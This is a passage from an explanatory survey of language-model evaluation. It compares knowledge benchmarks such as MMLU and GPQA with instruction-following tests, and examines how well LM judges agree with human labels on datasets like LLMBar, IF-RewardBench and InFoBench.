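The 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models score two points apart on the ordinary test, but one fails to follow the instruction more than three times as often as the other. Even the 25% is hard to interpret, because a model that responded to the unusual instruction by picking at random would also choose the right option a quarter of the time. Results also vary with wording. On a set of school science questions, the 4-billion model's failure rate averaged 36% across three phrasings, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

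This failure almost disappears in the largest model, so it may mainly affect small ones. But the trend has exceptions. When Farajidizaji and Raina asked for twice the answer to simple arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the undoubled answer on 18% of the problems it could solve in one set, compared with 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model. The study covers only one family of models. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) describes similar behaviour in advanced models, which may detect that none of the options is right and still choose the closest one.

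Knowledge and instruction following are not completely separate, because an instruction can also make a question harder. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that requiring structured output made every open-weight model it tested worse at reasoning and writing, while recent closed models showed little or no decline. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy. Part of the drop in scores that Murthy and colleagues found could have the same cause, although they let their models reason before answering.

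Sorting errors by cause is also less reliable when a language model does it. In *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean test, GPT-5.4 sorted 5,808 wrong answers by type, including missing knowledge and failure to apply knowledge. When the researchers supplied the missing knowledge for 702 of the questions, the tested models corrected more of the knowledge errors, as expected, but they also corrected most of the application errors.

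### The most probable option and the written answer

Scoring by letter probabilities avoids many of these difficulties because the model doesn't have to write anything. But the option the scorer records may differ from the one a user would read in the model's written answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models MMLU questions and told them to reply with a single letter. For each question, they recorded which letter was the most probable first token and used a trained classifier to identify which option the written reply chose. The two answers differed on 9% to 15% of questions for three models from Mistral, 13% for the largest Llama 2 model, and 51% for the smallest. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens.

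A chat model often starts its reply with a word such as "Sure", and the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that position then don't reliably predict the answer it writes. First-token scoring and scoring of the written answer can still produce similar totals. Mixtral scored 66.3% by one method and 65.9% by the other, even though the two disagreed on 9% of its answers. The smallest Llama 2 refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. A user would notice these refusals at once, but first-token scoring still gives a normal-looking score.

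On opinion questions, the smallest Llama 2's first-token choice differed from its written answer up to 66% of the time. Telling models to start with a letter reduced this mismatch for most of them but did not eliminate it. Adding a solved example to the prompt could increase it. After an example that ended "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 had C as its top first token about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers are also less sensitive to prompt changes than first-token choices. First-token scoring can therefore underestimate what a chat model knows, and it hides failures to follow the instruction to give only a letter, such as refusals and opening phrases.

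Developers still use this kind of scoring, which can produce a forecast even when the model is answering a different question. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asks how many of a hundred readers would get it right. The permitted replies are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable next token for Qwen3-4B was a letter, because the model started by answering the quoted question. The scorer still compared the probabilities of the five numbers and reported a forecast.

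Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.49. AUC here is the probability that a reader who was right got a higher forecast than one who was wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62. Adding up the probabilities of all the permitted answers is a simple check. If the sum is close to zero, as it was here, the model is about to write something else. The risk extends to LM judges. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 judge configurations in OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, quote a lettered question and then read the judge's first A or B as its verdict.

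### Moving and relabelling the options

Letter probabilities also depend on where the right option stands. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and picks A whenever it doesn't know. If the right answers are spread evenly, it scores

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%

If the right answer is always A, it scores 100%, and if it is always D, 40%.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, changed the position of the right option in MMLU questions and tested 11 models. Llama-2-7B scored 42% with the original order, 66% when the right option always came first and 23% when it always came last. Yi-34B, the best model on the original test, varied less, from 66% to 78%. The paper's main finding is that small changes can move a model by up to eight places in the ranking, but in its data Llama-2-7B moves further, from last to first, when the right option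 always comes first.

Putting all the right answers in the same position is an extreme test that no leaderboard uses. Randomly shuffling the options is more realistic. On roughly 300 questions from three subjects, shuffling reversed the order of 12 of the 55 pairs of models and moved Yi-6B from third to ninth. Chance accounts for some of this, because 300 questions are too few to rank models with similar scores reliably. Rankings stayed almost the same when the researchers removed the subject's name from the prompt or ended it with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:".

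Most of these models were small, and all are now old, but stronger models can also answer inconsistently. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at least 0.10 when it had to give consistent answers across altered sets of options. MedLlama3, a medical model with a similar uncorrected score, kept less than half of that score after a correction for inconsistency. These effects distort the measurement of knowledge but are weak evidence about instruction following, since a bias toward the first option doesn't break any instruction.

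When a model has to write the answer label itself, the label format can affect its score. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) gave 20 chat models the same MMLU questions with options labelled by letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and accepted only the bare label. Average accuracy was 63% with numbers, 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals. A 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model scored 64% with numbers and 0.03% with letters. Because the questions were the same, missing knowledge can't explain the drop, and the model presumably wrote the letters in some form that the scorer rejected.

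Lim and Lim also deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. A model that guessed among the permitted labels would score 25%. The average with letters was 13.9%, which suggests that only about 56% of replies were a bare permitted letter. This strict scoring makes a knowledge score partly a test of instruction following, but the total doesn't show whether a model lacked knowledge or failed to follow the instruction. It also penalises a harmless full stop as heavily as a wrong fact. The experiment used compressed models, and some handled every format. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, scored about 80% with all three kinds of label.

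### Answering without options

Another way to test what a model knows is to remove the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) first checked how much the options reveal about the answer. They trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, and a trained model can often tell them from the right one. A right choice is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, although this experiment doesn't prove that ordinary models use such clues when they can also read the question.

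In the proposed alternative, answer matching, the tested model first answers the question alone, in its own words. A second language model then receives the question, the answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. The second model is a kind of LM judge, but comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than determining without one whether the answer is true.

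The team compared the methods on hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify, and used Scott's π, a close relative of Cohen's kappa, to measure how well each method agreed with the program. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, and 85% of its errors were passes for problems that the model couldn't solve without options. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference answer and 0.98 when it compared them with one. Even a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where people graded the answers, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did.

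Removing the answer options from GPQA lowered scores by more than 20 points, to 60% for the best models in the study. Small commercial chat models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up in the rankings, while some open models with strong multiple-choice scores fell. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underrate models tuned for conversation.

Answer matching has its own limitations. Many exam questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is true?"), and Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of theirs, which left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. They did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving vague or multiple answers. The method measures only knowledge, so a matcher would pass the castle answer despite the fourth bullet and the penicillin.

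### Faulty keys, leaked questions and saturation

All of these scores depend on the answer key. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, because the key is wrong, the question is unclear, or the number of correct options is not exactly one. A model that knew everything would lose marks on some of these questions, so a score in the mid-90s may already be close to the practical maximum.

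The faults are much more common in some subjects than in others. In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions had one. Among ten leading models, GPT-4 ranked near the top on the full set of Virology questions and Llama-3.1-405B ranked eighth. On the 43 sound questions, Llama tied for first with 0.93 and GPT-4 came last with 0.86, a difference of only three questions. Faulty answer keys make measurements of knowledge less accurate, mostly in a few subjects and among models with close scores. They don't affect measurements of instruction following, except that an assistant that rightly objects to a bad question gets no credit for it.

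The faulty questions can also help detect leakage, meaning that a model's training data included the test questions. A model that knows the subject should do worse on questions with a wrong answer key. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and Gema and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised the key. Alzahrani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 correctly filled in missing parts of MMLU questions in 29% of prompts that included a web address as a hint.

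If a model has trained on leaked test questions, it can answer them from memory, which inflates its knowledge score and doesn't show whether it follows instructions. Test makers can check for leakage by keeping some questions secret and comparing scores on the secret and public sets. Artificial Analysis did this in the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. If models had trained on the public questions, those scores should have been higher.

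Saturation is now the more obvious problem for older tests. CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks* lists GPQA Diamond scores from April 2026 of 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 90.5% for Kimi K2.6, with GPT-5 seventh at 89%. Specialists with doctorates score about 65% in their own field. The test has 198 questions, so first and seventh place are about six questions apart, and the 95% margin of error on each score is about four points. The top models on that list are effectively tied, and newer models have come out since. A saturated test still shows that a model knows the material, but not which of two good models knows more. The remaining gap may come from faulty answer keys or from formatting, as when assistants in Huang and colleagues' study left out GPQA's required last line.

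Two tests still leave models more room to improve. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions, some multiple-choice and some with short answers. In results from about August 2026, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. The company replaced MMLU-Pro with AA-Omniscience in its index, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) write in *AA-Omniscience* that the original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and tested both what a model can recall and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge.

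Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, when the test came out, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The October 2026 version dropped the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell as a result. This test is closer than MMLU to what users care about, because admitting ignorance also matters in conversation.

### What knowledge tests are good for

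The best argument for knowledge tests is that they catch plausible errors. Suppose the castle answer had exactly three bullets, named no drug, and explained that cold germs are bacteria in armour too thick for any medicine. A program checking the constraints would pass it, and a ten-year-old would probably like it. A model that had learned this falsehood would choose option D on the knowledge question, "cold bacteria resist most antibiotics", and get it wrong.

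A strong judge would notice this mistake, but it may miss mistakes in harder subjects. When Chandak and colleagues had frontier models judge answers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA without a reference, more than 80% of the judges' errors were wrong answers that they accepted. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) cites evidence that users also find models' explanations convincing and are misled when the explanations are wrong. Scoring against a fixed answer key doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation is. Although Chandak and colleagues want to replace multiple choice, they suggest reporting its results alongside those from answer matching, so that a model that does well only on answer matching raises suspicion.

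The people who built and adopted these tests generally did not present them as measures of conversation either. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind HELM, lists MMLU under knowledge. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) used MMLU to test factual knowledge. It tested open-ended instructions separately, using human and model judges, because benchmark scores might not reflect how models handle real users' requests. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, also tests the two separately, with MMLU-Pro for knowledge and IFEval for instructions. It uses a language model to verify the knowledge answers because exact matching can reject correct answers that are worded differently.

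The criticism is therefore fair when someone chooses a chat assistant from a ranking based only on knowledge tests, like the first Open LLM Leaderboard. It is much weaker against a developer who reports knowledge as one score among several. But separate scores don't show how often a model answers correctly and follows instructions in the same response, which is Murthy and colleagues' main complaint. A model that gets 90% on a knowledge test and 90% on a test of constraints would satisfy both at once on 81% of requests if the two were independent, and on fewer if following the format makes the question harder. Measuring the actual rate requires a test that asks for both in the same answer.

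## Tests of judges against human labels

Many requirements can only be checked by reading the answer, and developers usually give that job to an LM judge. To test a judge, researchers have people label answers, most often by choosing which of two follows the instruction better, and count how often the judge agrees. A judge that guesses at random will agree on about half of the pairs. This method scores each verdict separately, so a judge's errors don't average out as they do when it ranks models over hundreds of prompts.

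### Errors where people agree

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested language-model judges on a task about which people hardly disagree, so nearly every mismatch with the human labels is the judge's mistake. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven language models marked each answer correct or incorrect, with a list of accepted answers in the prompt. Three people who did the same marking agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with a Scott's π of 0.96. The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, reached a π of 0.87 or 0.88. Their scores for the nine models differed from the human scores by up to 5 points.

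Most of the judges were lenient. Thakur and colleagues model a judge as giving the right verdict in some share of cases and marking the answer correct with a fixed probability in the rest. They estimate that probability at 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for Llama-3-70B, compared with 0.5 for an unbiased judge. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" instead of "Edward VI". Judges may also miss such partial errors in instruction following, where a good assistant typically fails by missing one requirement out of several.

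The researchers also tried a plain text search that passed any response containing an accepted answer. Its verdicts agreed with human labels much less than the best judges' did (π of 0.64), but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people had (Spearman correlation of 0.99).

### Attractive answers to the wrong request

LLMBar applies the design to instruction following. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier test sets mixed instruction following with personal preference, since annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs. They assembled 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. They drew the 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference data, editing or discarding every pair in which neither answer was objectively better. They designed the other 319, the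 adversarial set, to mislead a judge.

For 134 of the adversarial pairs, the researchers matched an instruction with a similar but different one from the same collection. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger source answered the similar one. The judge therefore had to choose between a clumsy answer that addressed the original instruction and a polished one that didn't. The castle answer could serve as the polished one, since it would be an excellent reply to "Tell a ten-year-old how penicillin works." For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction. For 47, it directly wrote an attractive but unhelpful or incorrect answer, and the researchers made the last 46 pairs by hand.

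They then showed each candidate pair to four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. This filter partly explains why ChatGPT scored below chance on the adversarial set, but not why judges built on LLaMA-2-70B and Falcon-180B did too. A judge that scores well below 50% is favoring something in the wrong answers rather than guessing. Three smaller models trained to predict preferences picked the right answer in only 31% to 38% of the adversarial pairs.

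GPT-4 did much better, and its accuracy depended on the prompt:

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| The same, with rules | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| Rules, and reasons before the verdict | 94.5% | 76.6% |
| Rules, self-written criteria and a self-written reference answer | 96.0% | 82.8% |

The best prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial set by about ten points. Nearly eight of those points came from adding rules alone, one of which told the judge to prioritize whether an answer honestly carries out the instruction. Asking the judge to give reasons before its verdict reduced the gain. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favoured the superficially better answer even more strongly. Two experts who labelled a sample of the pairs agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial ones, or 95%, so GPT-4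 was still more than ten points below the human level.

### The judge model and the grading prompt

Zeng and colleagues compared prompts on only five models. In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) combined 25 open models with 15 evaluation protocols (ways of prompting the judge) and tested all 375 combinations on four sets of labelled pairs. Two were the halves of LLMBar, the third came from MT-Bench, and the fourth contained summaries written in response to a specific request.

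The choice of model mattered far more than the protocol. Averaged over protocols, accuracy ranged from 50% for Gemma-2B, no better than guessing, to 84% for Llama-3.1-405B. Averaged over models, it ranged only from 61% for the worst protocol to 68% for the best. The models also ranked in nearly the same order under every protocol. Their ranking under one simple prompt had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with their average over all fifteen protocols.

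Elaborate protocols mostly failed to beat Zeng and colleagues' simple prompt, which asked for a verdict under a few rules. Staged debates between several roles lowered average accuracy. The protocol with the best average had the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. It mainly helped weak models, and it ranked seventh when each protocol was paired with its best model. Another protocol graded aspects such as accuracy, fluency and safety one at a time. It did best on the MT-Bench pairs but fell to 42% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, probably because a fluent answer to the wrong request does well on most of the aspects.

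The grading prompts of well-known benchmarks show a similar split. These are the accuracies of GPT-4o with each of them:

| Grading prompt | LLMBar, adversarial | Requested summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt with rules | 84.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 78.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| WildBench | 75.5% | 73.7% | 84.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 70.2% | 76.5% | 83.7% |

With the benchmark prompts, judges matched people's general preferences on MT-Bench slightly better, by four points, or only eight of 200 pairs. They were clearly worse at identifying which answer had done what was asked. A developer who picks a grading prompt because its results agree with votes may therefore get a worse measure of instruction following.

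### Ranking several imperfect answers

In each LLMBar pair, only one answer follows the instruction. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *IF-RewardBench* that newer judges are close to the top score on LLMBar. But developers often need to rank several answers that each meet some of the requirements, for example to decide which ones to reinforce in training. Wen and colleagues designed their test for this kind of ranking.

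The dataset has 842 instructions: 393 single requests, 202 conversations in which earlier turns set some of the constraints, and 247 that include a system prompt that takes priority over the user. Each instruction comes with a checklist of its constraints, 5.4 on average. For every instruction, one of 16 models wrote all eight answers, so they differ less in style than answers from different models would. The researchers removed answers that didn't enter any comparison, which left 6,011.

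Some instructions came with a program that checks the constraints. For the rest, two students from a trained group of 22 independently marked whether each answer met each constraint, and an inspector made spot checks and resolved the differences. Before the inspector's review, the two students' marks had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, so they sometimes disagreed even about whether an answer met a single constraint.

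The simplest way to turn these marks into preferences would be to count them, but then a surplus bullet and an unsuitable tone would weigh the same. Wen and colleagues use a stricter rule, known as Pareto dominance. Write j_vk = 1 if answer v meets constraint k and 0 if it doesn't. Answer v beats answer u only if

j_vk ≥ j_uk for every constraint k, and j_vk > j_uk for at least one.

This example uses the antibiotics request and four answers. Two are the castle and plain answers from before. The third, the textbook answer, has three bullets and names no drug but mentions "peptidoglycan synthesis". The fourth, the long answer, is simple and names no drug but has five bullets.

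| Answer | Three bullets | No drug named | Suits a ten-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Textbook | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Castle | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The plain answer beats the other three, and the long answer beats the castle answer. The rule doesn't rank the other two of the six pairs, so they are excluded. In one, the textbook answer meets two constraints and the castle answer only one, but the castle answer is better for a child. In the other, the textbook and long answers fail in different places.

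Two more people then reviewed every remaining pair, and the researchers kept only the 71% on which both confirmed the preference. They removed pairs in which both answers broke the same constraint but the supposed loser broke it less badly, and pairs in which the loser was better written. That left 9,145 preferences that are hard to dispute. But the test therefore doesn't cover choices between two answers that fail in different ways, which are common in practice and harder to make.

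Each judge went through the checklist for every answer, and the share of constraints it ticked became the answer's score. In a second version, judges saw no checklist and compared the answers in pairs. The table gives Kendall's tau between the resulting order and the human preferences:

| Judge | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with checklist | 0.789 | 0.714 | 0.761 |
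| Gemini-3-Pro, with checklist | 0.639 | 0.570 | 0.619 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, with checklist | 0.561 | 0.599 | 0.555 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no checklist | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with checklist | 0.359 | 0.412 | 0.415 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no checklist | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 |

Gemini-3-Pro was the best of the 22 judges, averaging 0.609 against 0.755 for people. Excluding ties, it ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly, and people about 88%. The human figure comes from a fresh group that followed the full labelling procedure, including the inspector, so it reflects a small, careful team rather than a single hurried reader. Models trained specifically to score answers did far worse, and none scored above 0.14.

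Nine judges did the task both with and without the checklist. On single requests, the checklist raised their tau by only 0.04 on average, and Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse with it. The average gain was 0.12 in conversations and 0.24 with system prompts, presumably because a judge without a checklist has to find the constraints scattered through the conversation before it can check them. Some judges also failed to give the system prompt priority over the user's message in short exchanges with few constraints.

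Judges were better at confirming that an answer met a constraint than at noticing that it didn't. Wen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's verdicts of one kind that are correct with the share of actual cases of that kind that it finds. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.91 for met constraints and 0.68 for violations, while people scored 0.92 and 0.74. The scores for met constraints are inflated because 74.6% of the constraints were met. A judge that marked every constraint as met would score roughly 0.85 for met constraints and zero for violations. Llama-3.3-70B scored about the same for met constraints, at 0.845, and 0.335 for violations.

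This weakness matters more as assistants improve. When Wen and colleagues grouped the answers by the strength of the model that wrote them, the judges ranked the answers of stronger models less accurately. They suggest that such answers are better and more alike. Simple arithmetic shows another reason. Suppose a judge flags 70% of real violations and wrongly flags 5% of the constraints that an answer meets. If a quarter of all constraints are violated, the share of its flags that are correct is

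0.25 × 0.70 / (0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 82%

If the assistant improves until it violates only one constraint in twenty, the share falls to

0.05 × 0.70 / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 42%

The judge is exactly as good as before, but most of its complaints are now false.

Judges did best on constraints involving numbers and formats, which a program can often check with less compute. They were furthest behind people on constraints involving style and situation, such as writing for a particular reader, where a program is of little use.

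Wen and colleagues took 300 new requests from an online chat service, had 15 judges pick the best of eight answers to each, and had people check the picks. Judges that ranked high on IF-RewardBench, a carefully filtered test, tended to make better picks. Rankings on older test sets predicted the quality of the picks less well.

### Judging conversational quality

A good answer does more than obey constraints. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of answers on relevance (defined as completing the user's request), naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The set has 2,205 pairs in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba, more than half of them in English. For each criterion, annotators chose an answer or declared a tie, and wrote down why. Twelve models then judged the same pairs.

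The best judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common label would have scored 66.0%, and no other judge beat that figure. The judges had trouble mainly with ties. People saw no difference in safety in 95% of the pairs and none in naturalness in 38%, but the judges often picked a winner anyway. On a measure that gives the three possible verdicts equal weight, nine of the twelve judges beat the constant answer, so their verdicts carried some information about human judgments. Even so, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 58.5 out of 100 on that measure for relevance and only 40.2 for naturalness, the criterion closest to how pleasant an assistant is to talk to.

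The judges also made the same mistakes. The five best agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28), and in 8.9% of the comparisons all five gave the same verdict and the human label contradicted it. Taking a majority vote of the five therefore did not help. It scored slightly below Gemini-2.5-Pro alone, and larger panels did worse. Judges from the same model family agreed with each other about as often as judges from different families. A panel drawn from several developers, like the one Artificial Analysis uses, protects against errors peculiar to one model but not against errors that all the models share.

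Developers often read a judge's explanation to decide whether to trust its verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues tested this practice by having annotators in three languages read explanations without seeing the request or the answers, then say which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge's verdict differed from the human label, annotators recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human one from only 2%, so the explanations argued coherently for conclusions that people had rejected. Asking judges for explanations also had little effect on accuracy. It raised the average score by 1.4 points when the judge handled all five criteria at once and lowered it by 1.5 when each criterion had a separate prompt.

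One annotator labelled each pair and another person reviewed the result, so nobody can calculate how often two people would have agreed. Annotators marked 2.5% of pairs as ties for naturalness in Hindi and 95.1% in French. The languages differ in their answers and sample sizes, but a gap that wide suggests that annotators also had different ideas of when a difference counts. Some of the judges' errors may therefore be disagreements with one person's habits. The test also covers only single answers, not whole conversations.

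Judges do much better with a narrow question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge decided whether responses broke one particular rule. The judge agreed with a person in 86.7% of cases (kappa 0.71), and two people agreed with each other in 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

### Long answers

Nearly all of these tests use answers of a few hundred words at most, while people now ask assistants for whole reports. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,944 expert-labeled judging tasks with answers that average about 9,250 tokens. The answers include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning.

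The researchers tested eight judges, among them GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, with and without a grading rubric or reference material. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, was right 67% of the time, and the average over all combinations was 56%. Random guessing would score about 50%, but the figure varies by task because some tasks allow ties, which a judge has to match exactly.

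Supplying references raised average accuracy from 53% to 59% on the tasks that had them. About three quarters of that gain came from a single task, judging whether the final answer of a long argument was correct, where accuracy rose from 55% to 82%. References helped little with judging the organisation or depth of a document. Rubrics made judges more accurate on research reports, but less accurate on the content of surveys and on medical reviews.

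Length alone does not explain the low scores. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily with answer length in three of the six data sets but not in the other three. Their examples suggest that the judge also overrates detailed answers that largely miss the question. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general software syntax, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. Another user asked about Anthropic's "Streamable HTTP" and got 14,000 tokens about a different kind of streaming. The judge treated the two as the same and gave the answer 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. LLMBar deliberately includes shorter answers like this second one, which respond thoroughly to a related but different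 question.

### Limits of the labels

A human label records one reading of a request, and other readings may be just as defensible. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes 176 cases in which a judge rated the link between instruction and answer as strong and the annotators rated it as weak. Typically, the prompt was a request such as "Explain a belief" and the answer explained what a belief is. The annotators counted this as a failure, but many people would accept it. Apart from this pattern, the judge agreed with people on instruction following nearly as well as on the other criteria.

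Researchers often merge several people's ratings into one label, which hides the differences between raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three data sets of software texts in which several people had rated each item. For nearly half of the commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a change, six raters gave scores at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. Merging also smooths out the variation in individual ratings, so comparing the judge with the merged label, but people only with each other, favours the judge. The paper instead compared each person with the median of the others, and by that standard the best judge from each original study scored below people.

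Some judges had seemed to outperform people on the items that people disputed most. He et al. tested this on code summaries by putting a person in the judge's place, and that person also appeared to outperform the other raters. Selecting items because the other raters disagree on them lowers those raters' agreement but does not affect that of the person in the judge's place. Claims that a judge is better than people on hard cases need the same test with a person in the judge's place.

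A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test items. GPT-4 with a plain prompt was right on 93.5% of LLMBar's natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones, but neither figure is its accuracy on the requests that a particular assistant receives. Wen and colleagues made their test harder than ordinary use by keeping only instructions that a language model had rated as complex, then made it easier by removing the ambiguous pairs. Such tests are good for comparing judges, but a developer who wants to know how often a judge errs on their own assistant's answers has to label a sample of them.

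The judges in these studies are older than the strongest models of December 2026, and evidence on newer ones is limited and mixed. He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on their software texts and found no consistent gain over judges such as GPT-4. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had judges rate how openly a model remarks that it is being tested, and newer judges matched human ratings better. Claude Opus 5 came first, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. But the human ratings covered only 65 transcripts and came from one of the paper's authors, who could see the judges' verdicts and reasons while rating. Neither study measures instruction following in chat. A current judge may well beat Gemini-3-Pro's 0.609 on that task, but it would also have to grade current assistants, whose mistakes are rarer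 and harder to find.

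## Tests of judges that work through a checklist

A judge that compares whole answers can favor a lively answer even when it breaks a constraint. The main proposed fix is to split the instruction into a checklist, have the judge answer a yes-or-no question about each item, and report the share of items met. In IF-RewardBench, a checklist helped judges most when the constraints were scattered through a conversation or came from a system prompt. Whether the score is trustworthy depends on how often judges get individual items right and on what the checklist contains.

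### Scoring by the share of items met

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, gave the method its usual form. An expert split each of 500 instructions into yes-or-no questions, 2,250 in all, and a second expert checked them. If instruction i has m_i items, and r_ij is 1 when the answer meets item j and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = Σ r_ij / Σ m_i

with both sums running over the whole benchmark.

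The antibiotics request yields a checklist of four questions. Does the answer explain why antibiotics don't cure colds? Does it have exactly three bullet points? Does it avoid naming any drug? Would a ten-year-old understand it? The plain answer meets all four requirements and scores 1, while the castle answer meets two and scores 0.5. The textbook answer is too hard for a ten-year-old and the long answer doesn't have exactly three bullet points, but each meets the other three requirements, so both score 0.75. Unlike a win rate, each score comes with a record of which requirements the answer failed.

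Near misses count as failures. If an instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and one has two sentences, the answer fails that item.

A high share of items met can still mean that many users get an answer with something wrong. GPT-4 Turbo met 89.1% of the items in the harder half of InFoBench, where instructions have 6.29 items on average. If its misses were independent of each other, it would satisfy a typical instruction in full only

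0.891^6.29 = 48%

of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since misses tend to cluster in the same answers.

Checklists also make people more consistent. Three experts rated five models' answers to 50 of the instructions, first with a grade from 1 to 5 and then item by item on a checklist. Qin and colleagues converted both sets of ratings into verdicts on which of two models had done better. The experts' agreement on these verdicts, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.28 with grades and 0.53 with checklist items. Some of the gain may come from always grading first, because the experts had already read every answer once when they started on the items.

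Working through the items one after another, GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. The judging cost $19 with GPT-4, $188 with crowd workers and $1,416 with experts.

### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, extends the idea to requirements that the user never stated. Someone who asks about a cough rarely asks for warning signs, but a physician would expect a good answer to include them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as 5,000 health conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections adds 7 points in one conversation, and recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one subtracts 8 in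 another.

GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. The score for one conversation is

points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

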